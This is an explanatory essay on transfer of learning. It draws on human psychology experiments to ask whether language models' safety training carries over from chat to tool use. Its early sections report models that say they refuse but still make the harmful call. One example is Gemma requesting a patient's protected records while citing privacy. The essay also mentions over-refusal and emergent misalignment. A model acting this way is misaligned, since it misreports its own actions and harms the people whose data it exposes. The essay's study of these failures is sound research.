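# Why safety training might transfer in one direction but not the other

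## What transfer is and three ways it can be lopsided

Transfer of learning occurs when training in one situation changes behaviour in another. Psychologists have measured it in people since 1901. It matters for artificial intelligence because developers cannot train a system on every situation it will meet, so they train it on some and count on the effects carrying over to others. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, has usually learned to decline harmful requests in conversation. Developers then give the model tools, which are software functions that look up records, send messages or move money, and hope that it will also decline harmful requests to use them.

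Often only part of a model's safety training transfers from chat to tool use. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, wrote 384 harmful requests set in finance, healthcare, education and law, and gave each one to five openly available models, both as plain chat and with tools available. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B refused 75% of them in chat. With tools, it made an unsafe call on 52% of the requests it had refused in chat, and the other four models did so on between 10% and 29%. In one exchange with tools, a user asked Google's Gemma 3 27B to pull a patient's full record quietly, without an access request. The model wrote that it could not do this and cited patient privacy, but in the same turn it called the records tool and requested protected health information. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, had already found this split between words and actions in six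 leading models.

Some of the gap may come from wording, because Gupta and colleagues' tool requests name the tools while their chat requests never mention them. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) partly separates the effect of wording from the effect of tools. In its experiments, much of the change in refusal had already appeared when a tool was merely present, before anyone told the model to act.

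In transfer research terms, chat is here the source (the training situation) and tool use is the target (the test situation). In *Transfer of Learning*, Perkins and Salomon (1992) call transfer positive when learning in one context improves performance in another, as when knowing how to drive a car helps someone learn to drive a truck faster. Transfer is negative when earlier learning makes performance worse, as when someone carries the word order of a first language into a second. Zero transfer means the training had no effect on the target. Perkins and Salomon also distinguish near transfer, to a target much like the source, from far transfer, to one that looks quite different, but they concede that neither term has an exact measure. The line between transfer and ordinary learning is also unclear, because any later test differs from the training in some way, even if only in the time of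 day.

All these terms describe a change caused by training. Gupta and colleagues instead measured how finished models behave in two situations. They had no version of Qwen3-14B without its refusal training, so the published rates can't show whether that training transferred to tool use. Without it, the model might have made unsafe calls on 90% of the same requests, in which case the training helped a great deal but still left a model that nobody should trust with patient records. Or it might have made them on the same 52% as the trained model, in which case nothing transferred.

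### How developers train a language model

Training starts with pretraining, in which an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that it gets better at predicting what comes next in an enormous body of text. The pretrained model can continue almost any kind of text, such as a recipe or a threat, but it doesn't consistently answer questions or consistently decline them.

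Developers then shape the model's behavior, mostly in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they supply example responses and adjust the weights until the model tends to produce similar ones. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The grader can be a person, a program that checks an answer, or a second model that predicts which response people would prefer. Some developers add synthetic document training, in which the model learns from machine-written articles and stories rather than example conversations. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) places this step between pretraining and the fine-tuning that teaches behavior.

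Safety training works the same way but rewards different behavior. Refusal training rewards a model for declining harmful requests. Developers usually mix in harmless requests and reward proper answers to them, because a model that sees only refusals can start declining innocent requests that look like harmful ones, a problem called over-refusal. Honesty training rewards a model for admitting that it does not know something, not inventing sources, and reporting failed tests as failed. A grader that cannot check the facts may reward answers for sounding honest, whether or not they are.

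Harmlessness training is broader than refusal training. It rewards a model for avoiding harm in its answers or actions, and refusing is one way to do that. The distinction matters in the Gemma exchange, where the model wrote a reply that would pass as a refusal but requested the record anyway. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the AI company Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models, nearly all the harmlessness training consisted of chats without tool calls. The researchers later found chat-only training that changed how models behaved when they had tools.

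### Putting a number on transfer

Measuring transfer requires testing a model at least twice, before and after training. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, did this in a small experiment on seven models. They fine-tuned each model on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 harmless requests paired with ordinary answers. None of the training examples included tool calls. They then gave the models 296 other harmful requests, each with a web address and a tool for fetching the page, and counted how often each model called the tool. Mistral-Nemo-12B's rate of tool calls on harmful requests fell by 61.5 percentage points, Hermes-3's by 54.8 and Llama-3.1-8B's by 19.6. These three models still called the tool for 95% to 99% of harmless requests, so they had not simply lost the ability to use it.

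That is positive transfer from chat to tools. The same training also produced some negative transfer, since Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped calling the tool even for harmless requests. Nawal and colleagues trained each model only once, so repeating the training could give somewhat different figures.

Whether a fall of 61.5 points is a lot depends on what training on the target itself would have achieved. The transfer score makes the comparison explicit:

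Transfer score = (target result after source training − untrained result) ÷ (target result after target training − untrained result)

Every result in the formula is measured on the target. "Untrained" means before the training under study, though the model may already have had other training. Suppose a model declines 20% of harmful tool tasks. After refusal training in chat, it declines 50%. Another copy, trained directly on tool tasks, declines 80%. The score is (50 − 20) ÷ (80 − 20), or 0.5, because chat training produced half the improvement that direct training did. If the chat-trained copy had declined only 14%, the score would be −0.1. The score can exceed 1 if training on the source improves results on the target more than training on the target does. A model that scores 1 is not necessarily safe, since in this example it would still carry out 20% of the harmful tasks.

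Nawal and colleagues never trained a model directly to withhold the call, so the denominator of the fraction is unknown. Their results still give a lower bound on the score. Mistral-Nemo-12B called the tool on 89.9% of harmful requests before the extra training, so direct training could have lowered that rate by at most 89.9 points. Its score is therefore at least 61.5 ÷ 89.9, or about 0.68. The same calculation gives at least 0.65 for Hermes-3 and 0.28 for Llama-3.1-8B.

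Other measures of transfer mean different things. Tiong, Zhao and colleagues (2024) use the most similar one in *What Are We Measuring When We Evaluate Large Vision-Language Models?* They trained four models that handle both images and text on 23 tasks and tested them on 29. They divide each gain by the largest gain that any source produced on that target, and the best source was usually the target's own training data. An older formula from pilot training measures time saved. In an example from Payne's *Conducting Studies of Transfer of Learning* (1982), students who start in a simulator need 5 hours in the aircraft where others need 10, a transfer of 50%.

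Research on human perception often divides the gain on an untrained task by the gain on the trained one to get a transfer index. In *Bottom-up and top-down influences at untrained conditions determine perceptual learning specificity*, people practised judging the tilt of a pattern and improved their thresholds by 42%. At right angles to the practised tilt they improved by 12%, and the average index was 0.25. The index measures how much of the learning transferred, but not how much more the untrained task could improve. In *Sharpening coarse-to-fine stereo vision by perceptual learning*, an index of 0.67 for one untrained pattern looked like nearly complete transfer, but 13 sessions of direct practice on that pattern then improved performance by a further 29%.

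### Three asymmetries and the experiment for each

Someone who calls the transfer of safety training lopsided may be making any of three claims. The claims sound similar, and people often confuse them.

Directional asymmetry means that training on A helps B more than training on B helps A. Testing for it requires training on A and, separately, on B, and testing both tasks before and after each. *A supramodal and conceptual representation of subsecond time* reports an experiment of this kind on human hearing and vision. One group practised telling apart very short time intervals they heard, and another group practised with intervals they saw. The table gives the improvement in each sense, in log units of the smallest difference people could detect.

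| Practice | Gain in hearing | Gain in vision |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Vision | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The transfer score is 0.12 ÷ 0.20, or 0.6, from hearing to vision, and 0.05 ÷ 0.30, or about 0.17, from vision to hearing. The 0.05 gain was too small to distinguish from zero. Dividing by the gain on the trained task instead gives 0.40 and 0.25, which is much less lopsided, so a claim about direction is hard to interpret without knowing which denominator was used. The groups had only seven and nine people, so the exact ratio deserves little weight, though earlier studies had found the same imbalance.

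Larger projects use the same layout. *The asymmetry of working memory training transfer*, a meta-analysis, pools studies of transfer in both directions between span tasks, where people hold a list in mind, and updating tasks, where they keep revising it. Transfer was unequal and favored updating. *Donors and Recipients* (2025) fine-tunes language models on one task in one language, tests them on the others, and averages the transfer from each language as a source and to each language as a target. Its scores are raw percentage-point changes, so a language with little room to improve would look like a poor recipient whatever the training.

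A capability-safety gap occurs when a model stays competent after a change of situation but its safe behaviour weakens or disappears. Finding one doesn't require training in the reverse direction, but it does require measuring both competence and safety before and after the change. Without the competence measure, a model that is bad at the task can look safe. Among the models that Gupta and colleagues tested under ordinary tool prompts, Command-R-7B had the lowest rate of unsafe calls, at 11% of harmful requests. But it also called tools on only 40% of harmless requests, against 83% for Llama-3.1-70B, and every call it made on a harmful request was unsafe. The safety measure can also be too narrow if it counts only tool calls. Before any extra training, Mistral-7B called the web tool on just 7.8% of the harmful requests from Nawal and colleagues, but it gave a harmful answer from memory on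 another 59.5%.

*Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026), which tests 30 models on workplace requests, uses matched harmless tasks to guard against the clumsiness problem. Models completed these tasks in 82.8% of 3,300 trials. In 8.57% of the cases with a substantive tool call, the model made a harmful call alongside a refusal or an ethical objection. The figures show that models can be both competent and unsafe when they have tools. But because every request came with tools, the figures don't show whether the models were less safe than they would have been in chat.

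A good-bad asymmetry would exist if narrow training in bad conduct spread more widely than equally narrow training in good conduct, or the reverse. The best-known candidate is emergent misalignment, broad bad behaviour that appears after training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour. By itself, this shows only that bad conduct can spread. Testing for the asymmetry requires two training sets that match in size, topic, format and narrowness but differ in whether the conduct is good or bad, followed by the same broad tests for both. The model's starting point also matters. If it already behaves well in 95% of the test situations (an invented figure), good training can raise that figure by at most 5 percentage points, while bad training can lower it by up to 95.

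Evidence for one of these asymmetries is not evidence for the others. Suppose, again with invented scores, that training transfers at 0.5 both from chat to tools and from tools to chat. Transfer is then equal in both directions, but a model trained only on chat could still show a wide capability-safety gap once it has tools, provided it stayed competent. The hearing and vision result concerns direction and doesn't involve safe or unsafe conduct. Experiments on emergent misalignment train on a narrow source and test on broad targets, so they don't show how training on the broad targets would affect the narrow one.

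The same goes for the refusal training that Nawal and colleagues ran. Their result supports positive transfer from chat to tools in three models. To compare directions, researchers would have to train new copies of those models to withhold harmful tool calls and then test them in chat. To compare how good and bad conduct transfer, they would have to train copies on a matched set of 80 chat examples in which the model goes along with the harmful request. Mistral-Nemo-12B would be a poor subject for the second comparison because it already called the tool on 89.9% of harmful requests before training, so it could get worse by only about 10 percentage points.

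## How far learning carries over in people

Around 1900, many educators defended teaching Latin and geometry on the grounds that these subjects trained the mind, even if pupils never used them again. Psychologists call this doctrine formal discipline. It holds that hard subjects strengthen general faculties such as attention and reasoning, as exercise strengthens a muscle, and that a stronger faculty helps with every task that uses it. If that were right, the similarity between the training and a test would hardly matter.

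Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, tested the doctrine that practice builds a general power of observation or judgment. They measured how well people did a task, trained them on a closely related one, and then measured the first task again. If practice built such a power, people should have improved on the first task, especially since the two tasks were so similar.

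In one experiment by Thorndike and Woodworth, six people guessed the areas of paper rectangles of a single shape, and of triangles, circles and irregular figures of similar size. They then practised on rectangles of that one shape, checking the true area after each guess. One person, E. B., finished practice with an average error of 0.4 square centimetres. On the test, without these corrections, E. B.'s error fell from 9.8 to 4.1 for the practised shape but only from 10.5 to 7.9 for the other figures. Five of the six did relatively better on the practised shape, and two people became worse at judging the other figures.

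The benefit of practice in reading for detail was just as narrow. One subject, W., spent about 250 minutes marking the verbs on printed pages, which cut the time for the task from 617 to 431 seconds and the errors from 22 to 11. When W. marked other parts of speech, the time fell only from 42 minutes 36 seconds to 40 minutes 55 seconds, and the errors rose from 15 to 50.

These were rough experiments on a handful of people, and Thorndike and Woodworth claimed to show only general tendencies. The pages they used before and after training differed in difficulty. Eight people who took three of the tests twice with no training in between also got faster, though they missed more words, so familiarity probably explains some of the small gains in speed. Still, people improved so much less on similar tasks than on the one they practised that the results were hard to reconcile with a general faculty.

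Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that "spread of practice occurs only where identical elements are concerned" in both the trained function and the tested one. By a function they meant any mental performance, from spelling to chess. In 1903 Thorndike stated more exactly that a change in one function alters another "only in so far as the two functions have as factors identical elements", and that the second function changes by the amount due to the change in those shared elements. *An ecological theory of learning transfer in human activity* (2024) reprints the passage.

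So two tasks with nothing in common should show no transfer, however demanding the training was. When tasks overlap, the gain should depend on how much the shared parts improved. Practice on a different task should also never beat equal practice on the target itself, which would cap the transfer score at 1. The 2024 review calls this last prediction false, because some changes that make a training task less like the target improve transfer.

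Later evidence mostly went against formal discipline. Perkins and Salomon report that Thorndike compared students who had and had not taken Latin and found that Latin gave no advantage in other subjects. The National Research Council's *Learning and Transfer* (2000) describes a college student who practised recalling strings of digits for well over a year and went from about seven digits to more than 70. The student knew many running records and learned to group the digits into race times. When tested on strings of letters, the student could recall only about seven.

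### Nine kinds of distance

None of this gives a way to measure how far apart two situations are, and psychologists spent the rest of the century disagreeing about whether far transfer occurs. In *When and where do we apply what we learn*, Barnett and Ceci (2002) blame the deadlock on comparisons of "apples and oranges". Researchers had used the word "far" for tests that differed from the training in very different ways. Barnett and Ceci instead propose nine dimensions, three for the content of what transfers and six for the context in which people learn it and use it.

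The table applies them to an invented case in which a chemistry student learns to check that the units match before trusting a calculation.

| Dimension | A near test | A far test |
|---|---|---|
| Learned skill | Repeats the exact steps from class | Uses the general idea that unlike quantities don't add |
| Performance change | Does the same check faster | Approaches a problem differently |
| Memory demands | The teacher says to check the units | Nobody mentions units |
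| Knowledge domain | Another chemistry problem | A household budget |
| Physical context | The same classroom | The kitchen at home |
| Temporal context | The same afternoon | Ten years later |
| Functional context | A graded exercise | Paying the bills |
| Social context | Working alone | Talking it over with a partner |
| Modality | Writing | Speech |

An example at the far end of every row is an adult who, ten years later, interrupts a conversation about money to point out that the rent is monthly and the insurance yearly. Most tests are far on some dimensions and near on others. A chemistry exam ten years later differs from the original class mainly in time. If the student makes the remark about the bills on the evening after class, little time has passed, but the subject, place and purpose are all very different. The dimensions have no common unit, so nobody can say which of these two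 cases is farther overall.

That is why Barnett and Ceci call it misguided to estimate a single effect size for far transfer. The average would depend on which combinations researchers happened to have tried. They conclude that there is substantial evidence for transfer under some conditions, but that the critical conditions for many important questions remain untested.

### What brain training trains

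Sala, Aksayli and colleagues (2019), in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, still estimated a single effect for cognitive training, the modern successor to formal discipline. People practise demanding activities in the hope of raising their general ability. The most studied kind of training exercises working memory, the capacity to hold and manipulate information for a few seconds. Other kinds use video games, music, chess, or games that include physical exercise. The researchers pooled 14 earlier meta-analyses, which together covered 332 samples and 21,968 people. They expressed each effect as the trained group's gain minus the control group's gain, in standard deviations, which is different from a transfer score.

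Working memory training improved people's scores on other memory tests by 0.30 standard deviations on average. Some of that could be a placebo effect, since people who believe they are in training may try harder on the test. Sala and colleagues therefore looked separately at studies with an active control group, whose members did another engaging and mentally demanding activity. In those studies the effect was 0.24, or 0.19 after a further correction for publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often. So near transfer is real but modest. Sala and Gobet's separate meta-analysis, *Working memory training in typically developing children*, found that the gain on a memory test was proportional to the test's similarity to the trained task.

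Far transfer, to tests of things like reasoning and language, disappeared with active controls and a correction for publication bias. In *Cognitive training*, Gobet and Sala list average effects of 0.04 to 0.19 across programmes and populations before any correction, and −0.03 to 0.02 after both adjustments. The evidence is weakest for chess, because very few chess studies had an active control group.

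Gobet and Sala also answer the objection that the average combines programmes too different to compare. The results differ by no more than chance allows, whereas they should differ by more if some programmes worked and others didn't. They argue that researchers should test whether programmes differ rather than assume it, and they seem right on that point.

But the studies in the pool differ little on Barnett and Ceci's dimensions. All the outcomes were scores on cognitive or academic tests, and all were measured immediately after the training because too few studies had followed people up. The pooled results are strong evidence that practising memory tasks or playing video games does not make people generally cleverer. Sala and colleagues go well beyond that evidence when they call the lack of generalization "an invariant of human cognition". The studies tested attempts to strengthen a capacity,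 and they provide little evidence about whether people can carry a particular idea from one problem to another.

### Knowing something and noticing that it applies

In one puzzle, a patient has a stomach tumour that doctors cannot operate on. A strong ray would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue on the way in, and a weak ray would harm neither. One good answer, which few people think of, is to aim many weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

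Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave students a story with the same solution in a different setting. A general wants to capture a fortress, but any large force would set off the mines on the roads to it. The general splits the army into small groups that take different roads and arrive together. Some students also got a hint that a story they had read might help, without being told how. The table shows how many students proposed the converging rays, counting incomplete versions.

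| How students met the story | No fortress story | Story, no hint | Story and hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a page they could reread | 8% | Not tested | 76% |
| Memorised with two other stories | Not tested | 20% | 92% |
| Memorised alone | 10% | 41% | 76% |

The middle row is the most informative. Students memorised three stories in what they took to be a recall experiment, then tried to solve the tumour problem. Of the 12 students given the hint, 11 solved it, compared with 3 of the 15 who weren't. Gick and Holyoak suspect that only one of those three had connected the problem to the fortress story. Yet the two groups remembered that story equally well, recalling about 32 and 34 of its 43 parts. The students who failed remembered the story but didn't notice that it applied to the problem.

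Gick and Holyoak write that people may fail to use a helpful analogy because they cannot apply it, cannot find it in memory, or do not notice that it is relevant. The last row of the table roughly separates these failures. Of 17 students, 41% solved the problem unprompted, another 35% solved it after the hint, and 24% never did. The students who needed the hint had not noticed the connection, while those who never solved the problem could not use the story even after the experimenters pointed to it.

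The numbers are small, but Bauernschmidt replicated the effect of the hint in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*. Perkins and Salomon describe the same effect with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving rings between pegs. People who have worked on it usually fail to recognise it in a story about three monsters passing globes to one another, although the rules are logically equivalent. They can use what they learned once somebody points out the relationship.

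Even people who were looking for a connection did worse when the two problems had less in common. In another version of the military story, the general splits up the army in the same way, but to stage a parade for a dictator. Gick and Holyoak found that only 49% of students given this version solved the tumour problem, against 76% with the attack story, although they had the hint and the solution was almost word for word the same.

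A low score on an unaided test can therefore mean that people never learned the thing or that they learned it and didn't apply it. More teaching would help in the first case, and better cues in the second. The same ambiguity arises when a language model refuses a request in chat but carries it out with tools. Its refusal training may have taught it nothing that applies to tool use, or it may have taught something relevant that the new situation doesn't trigger.

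### The case against far transfer, and the reply

The psychologist Douglas Detterman wrote in 1993 that reviewers almost all agreed that little transfer occurs, and so anyone who wants people to know something should teach it to them directly. On this view, the 92% in the table doesn't count as transfer, because a student who solves the problem after hearing that a story may help is following an instruction, and people seldom get such instructions in everyday life.

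This is a strong argument about what people do when nobody helps them. It is less convincing as a claim about how much they could carry over, partly because many of the failures came after very little learning. The National Research Council gives the example of LOGO, a programming language that enthusiasts expected to improve children's thinking in general. Many studies found no such benefit, but many had also failed to check how much LOGO the children had learned, and often it was not enough to transfer. In a later study, teachers concentrated on the steps for finding and fixing errors. Their students went on to write directions for other people, and the share of correct directions rose from 33% to 55%. (Detterman could reply that the teachers had told the students these steps would be useful for the later task.)

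*An ecological theory of learning transfer in human activity* makes a similar criticism of the fortress experiments. It argues that reading a story once is barely learning, so on its account the experiments would test generalization, not transfer. This is a fair reason not to treat 20% as the most people can do. But the review also wrongly states that Gick and Holyoak saw transfer only after telling people the principle. Their hint did not include the principle, and some students showed transfer without any hint.

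Schwartz, Bransford and Sears (2005), in *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer*, offer a more fundamental reply. They argue that the classic transfer test misjudges important forms of knowing because it measures only what they call transferring out, in which someone applies finished knowledge to a new problem, alone and at once. People also transfer in, using earlier experience to learn more from a new situation.

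An experiment described by the National Research Council shows how a test can miss the way earlier work prepares people to learn. College students studied a theory of memory and then had to predict the results of a new memory study. One group summarised a text on the theory and heard a lecture. A second group compared simplified data from earlier experiments and heard the same lecture. A third worked with the data for twice as long but had no lecture. The second group did much better than the other two. Working with the data had prepared students to learn from the lecture, but the third group's results alone would have made that work look nearly useless.

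Thorndike and Woodworth recognized this gap in their own work. Their experiments measured ability rather than the ability to improve, and they allowed that training might raise the second without raising the first. Pilot trainers partly measure the ability to improve when they count the flying hours that a simulator saves. A test taken immediately after training doesn't measure it, so the cognitive training results don't show whether the trained groups would have learned something new faster. Nothing in those results suggests that they would have, and the optimists need to provide evidence for it.

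### What counts as similar

Nearly everyone in this dispute agrees that transfer depends on similarity, but they disagree about what similarity is. Gobet and Sala admit that their line between near and far is qualitative, though they think most cases are easy to classify. An IQ test, for example, is clearly far from a memory exercise. The fortress and tumour problems are harder to classify because they share almost nothing on the surface but almost all of their structure. Whether they count as near or far depends on which kind of similarity matters.

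Intuition is unreliable even for simpler tasks. The National Academies' *Transfer* describes an experiment in which bilingual people repeated a sentence in English or German 12 times, as fast as they could, and then said its translation in the other language. They said the translation as quickly as the practiced sentence, although the mouth movements were completely different. In another experiment, people spent 12 sessions of nearly 500 trials each checking sums with letters, such as whether A + 2 = D. Their time for each extra step through the alphabet fell from 486 milliseconds to 45. When they were then given ten new letters, their times went back almost to where they had started.

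Most people would have predicted the reverse of these results. Both results fit the theory of identical elements if the shared element is the meaning of the sentence in the first case and the memory of particular sums in the second. But someone who knew only the tasks could just as easily have chosen mouth movements in the first case and the method of counting in the second, and predicted the opposite.

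Thorndike and Woodworth left themselves the same freedom. One of their six subjects, Be., broke the pattern by improving more on the unpractised figures than on the practised rectangles. They explained that Be. had discovered a constant error in the guesses and formed a habit of correcting for it, and they counted this habit as an identical element. That may well be what happened, but if an element can be as general as a habit of correcting one's own mistakes, it is hard to imagine a result that would count against the theory. More than a century later, the 2024 review still describes the nature of an identical element as "largely unspecified".

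The National Academies report that Singley and Anderson wrote 107 rules that could simulate a person using three different text editors. Some rules applied to all three editors, some to two and some to only one. The researchers predicted that people would learn a second editor faster the more of its rules they already knew from the first, and the data strongly supported this. The prediction could have failed, because the rules did not depend on how much transfer people later showed. Without a list like this, saying that learning transferred because two situations were similar just restates that it transferred. But the number of shared rules is the same in both directions, so that number alone can't explain why training on one task sometimes helps another more than the reverse.

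## Why training on A can help B more than B helps A

Psychologists often treat similarity as closeness instead of counting shared parts. They picture each task as a point in a space whose dimensions are the task's features, such as how fast it must be done or how much memory it takes. In one common formula, S = e^(−cd), the similarity S shrinks as the distance d between two points grows, and the constant c sets how quickly.

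If transfer scores depend only on similarity, and similarity depends only on the distance between two tasks, then the scores from A to B and from B to A must be equal, because distance is the same in both directions. This holds for any formula and any measure of distance. Raw gains can still differ if one task leaves more room to improve, but the transfer score should correct for most of that. Truly unequal scores would therefore mean either that similarity doesn't behave like a distance or that transfer depends on something besides similarity.

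### A similarity that depends on direction

Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, rejected the idea that similarity behaves like a distance. In Tversky's contrast model, each object is a collection of features. Shared features make two objects more similar, and features that belong to only one of them make them less so:

S(A, B) = f(shared) − α f(only in A) − β f(only in B)

Here f measures a set of features, in the simplest case by counting them, and α and β are weights of zero or more. *Transfer asymmetry* (Yamaguchi, 2025) applies the model to training, with A as the source and B as the target. Features found only in A are missing at the test, and α sets how much their absence matters. Features found only in B are new at the test, and β sets how much they matter.

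Yamaguchi illustrates this with responses made by hand and by voice, because in an earlier experiment a habit had carried over from hand to voice but not from voice to hand. Suppose the two share 10 features, while hand responses have 5 of their own, such as moving the fingers, and vocal responses have 3, such as using a microphone. (Yamaguchi chose these counts arbitrarily.) Suppose also that new features bother people more than missing ones, so that α is 0.2 and β is 0.8. Then:

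- Hand to voice: 10 − 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 3 = 6.6
- Voice to hand: 10 − 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 5 = 5.4

In general, the similarity from A to B exceeds the similarity from B to A by (β − α) × (features only in A − features only in B), which here is 0.6 × 2, or 1.2. The shared features cancel out, so the two similarities differ only if the weights differ and one task has more distinctive features than the other. When β is larger than α, transfer is better from the task with more distinctive features. When α is larger, the direction reverses, so if α were 0.8 and β were 0.2, the two results would swap.

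### Yamaguchi's experiments

The Simon effect is that people respond faster when the correct key is on the same side as the thing they are responding to, even if the side is irrelevant. Yamaguchi tested this with 395 students at Purdue University, who saw red or green circles on the left or right of a screen and pressed a left or right key according to the colour. The size of the effect is the extra time they took when the circle and the correct key were on opposite sides.

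About two thirds of the students first did 84 training trials with white circles, always pressing the key on the side opposite the circle. If that habit carried over to the test, it should have reduced the Simon effect or even reversed it. The other students, the control group, took the test without training.

The first experiment, with 198 students, compared two ways of responding. Some students pressed the two keys with their left and right index fingers. Others moved one index finger from a central key to the left or right key. The table shows the Simon effect in milliseconds.

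| Training | Tested moving one finger | Tested pressing with two fingers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 15 |
| Moving one finger | 12 | 13 |
| Pressing with two fingers | 21 | −5 |

The transfer score from pressing to moving is (45 − 21) ÷ (45 − 12), or about 0.73. From moving to pressing it is (15 − 13) ÷ (15 + 5), or 0.10. (The paper's summary of this experiment appears to swap the two conditions, but its data tables and general discussion agree with these figures.)

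Yamaguchi suggests that pressing with two fingers has more features of its own, because the fingers as well as the keys have left and right positions. The contrast model then matches the observed direction of transfer if β is larger than α. But nothing fixed the weights in advance, so a larger α would have fitted the opposite result just as well. Yamaguchi concedes that the model is "too general to generate specific predictions" for these experiments and treats it as a framework for interpreting them.

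It is also unclear whether transfer was asymmetric at all. Yamaguchi found strong evidence of transfer from pressing to moving and moderate evidence of no transfer from moving to pressing, but did not test whether the two directions differed. The baselines were also very different, at 45 and 15 milliseconds. The reported statistics suggest that each comparison with the control group has a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of about 8 milliseconds. In the pressing test, direct training changed the effect by only 20 milliseconds, so an 8-millisecond error would change the transfer score by 0.4.

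If the true score were 0.5 in both directions, training on pressing should have cut the effect in the moving test by 16.5 milliseconds, but the cut was 24. Training on moving should have cut the effect in the pressing test by 10 milliseconds, but the cut was 2. Both results are about one standard error from the prediction, so symmetrical transfer could easily have produced this table.

The second experiment, with the other 197 students, makes the ratios look even less trustworthy. Everyone pressed keys with two fingers, either on a keyboard with the keys 17 centimetres apart or on a small response box with the keys 7.5 centimetres apart. Yamaguchi reports no asymmetry, but the same calculation gives a score of 0.55 (17 ÷ 31) from box to keyboard and 1.35 (23 ÷ 17) from keyboard to box, a wider gap than in the first experiment. Most of the statistical evidence for transfer between the two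 devices was inconclusive, so the gap is weak evidence of asymmetry.

Yamaguchi's explanation for the pattern in the second experiment is that students may have learned the habit better on the keyboard, perhaps because its keys were farther apart. In that case the keyboard would be the better source for both tests, however similar the two devices are. The contrast model has no term for how well people learn from the source.

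### From algebra to physics and back

Bassok and Holyoak (1989), in *Interdomain Transfer Between Isomorphic Topics in Algebra and Physics*, found a much larger asymmetry between two school topics with the same mathematics. The algebra topic was arithmetic progressions, which are sequences that grow by the same amount at every step, and the physics topic was motion with constant acceleration. A typical algebra problem asks about a weekly allowance that starts at 50 cents and rises by 25 cents every birthday. A typical physics problem asks about a train travelling at 30 metres per second that gains 5 metres per second every second. The first term of the sequence corresponds to the starting speed, the constant increase to the acceleration, and the number of terms to the time.

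Bassok and Holyoak predicted the direction of the asymmetry from how schools teach the two topics. Algebra books use neutral symbols and apply the equations to savings accounts, metal rods and rows of seats, so students can learn to try the equations whenever something grows by a constant amount. Physics books use symbols that stand for speed and acceleration, with units attached, and students learn to check that a body is moving in a straight line. Students who learn the equations this way have no reason to try them on a problem about a growing allowance.

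The main experiment had only 12 students, all able ninth-graders. Six studied the algebra chapter and six the physics chapter, each until they could solve every problem on a test. The next day, the experimenters gave them three problems from the topic they hadn't studied, presented these as a pretest for a new chapter, and didn't mention any connection between the topics. The table shows how many of the 18 problems in each cell the students tried to solve with the equations they had learned.

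| Studied | Used on algebra problems | Used on physics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 17 | 13 |
| Physics | 2 | 16 |

No student had used either set of equations before the training, so the transfer score is 13 ÷ 16, or 0.81, from algebra to physics and 2 ÷ 17, or 0.12, from physics to algebra. Both successes from physics to algebra came from one student. An earlier classroom study by the same researchers found the same imbalance, with 72% transfer from algebra to physics and none from physics to algebra.

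The students thought aloud as they worked, and the recordings suggest that the two kinds of transfer also felt different. Those who had studied algebra simply labelled the acceleration *d*, as if the train problem were another arithmetic progression. Of the six physics students, five never mentioned physics. The sixth made the connection slowly and by analogy, remarking that a tree's first diameter was "like the beginning speed".

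The asymmetry disappears if transfer is measured by correct answers. Both groups solved 94% of the unfamiliar problems, the physics students by adding up the terms one at a time or using general algebra they already knew. By this measure, transfer is about 0.7 from algebra to physics and 0.8 from physics to algebra, a difference too small to matter in groups of six. But the efficient method did not carry over from physics. This mattered most on the problem that asked for the sum of a series, which took the physics students an average of 3.89 minutes, compared with 2.07 for the algebra students on the matching problem.

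Students can learn a general method from motion problems if someone teaches it to them as a general method. To check whether motion problems were just poor material to learn from, Bassok and Holyoak taught the algebraic equations to 22 college students but gave each of them practice problems about only one subject. Those who practised on motion used the equations on 85% of later problems about money or people, while those who practised on money or people used them on 75% of motion problems. The students were older and weaker at mathematics than the ninth-graders, and only 22 of the 89 in the class attended every session, but these differences are unlikely to explain a change from about 10% to 85%.

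Transfer also depends on how the target problems are presented. Another 32 high school students learned the algebra and then tried the physics problems. Those who first read five pages defining speed and acceleration, without formulas, used the algebraic equations on 35% of the problems. Students who instead read five pages about physics in general used them on 59%, as did students who read only a short introduction. The material about motion seems to have made the problems look as though they required knowledge of motion.

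That last result fits the contrast model, in which new features in the target reduce transfer. The asymmetry is harder for the model to explain. Physics seems to have more features of its own than algebra, such as units and moving bodies, and it was the worse source. The model can produce this result only if α is larger than β, so that missing features matter more than new ones. To fit Yamaguchi's first experiment, β must be larger than α. The weights may well differ between solving equations and pressing keys, but without a rule for when they differ, the model can fit an asymmetry in either direction.

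### What the source teaches and what the target needs

The results in algebra and physics suggest a simpler explanation. Training on one task may teach the shared part in a form that both tasks can use, while training on the other teaches it in a form that works only on that task. If so, the more abstract task should transfer better. Transfer can differ by direction because training on A can teach much of what B needs even if training on B teaches little of what A needs.

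In *Perceptual learning in clear displays optimizes perceptual expertise*, Dosher and Lu (2005) found a similar pattern in vision, except that the source task was clean rather than abstract. Six people looked at a point on a screen and judged whether a small striped patch, shown briefly to the lower right, tilted left or right. The patch appeared alone in the clear condition and with random speckle, like television static, in the noisy condition. The researchers measured the faintest patch that each person could judge reliably.

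Three people practised on clear patches first and then switched to noisy ones, and the other three did the reverse. Everyone had tried both conditions before starting, and the first stage of practice lasted 22 blocks of 180 trials. Dosher and Lu estimated that training on clear patches first was equivalent to 15 to 25 blocks of direct practice on noisy ones, while training on noisy patches first was equivalent to between 0 and 2 blocks of direct practice on clear ones. The difference is large, though this estimate is closer to the pilot trainers' measure of time saved than to a transfer score.

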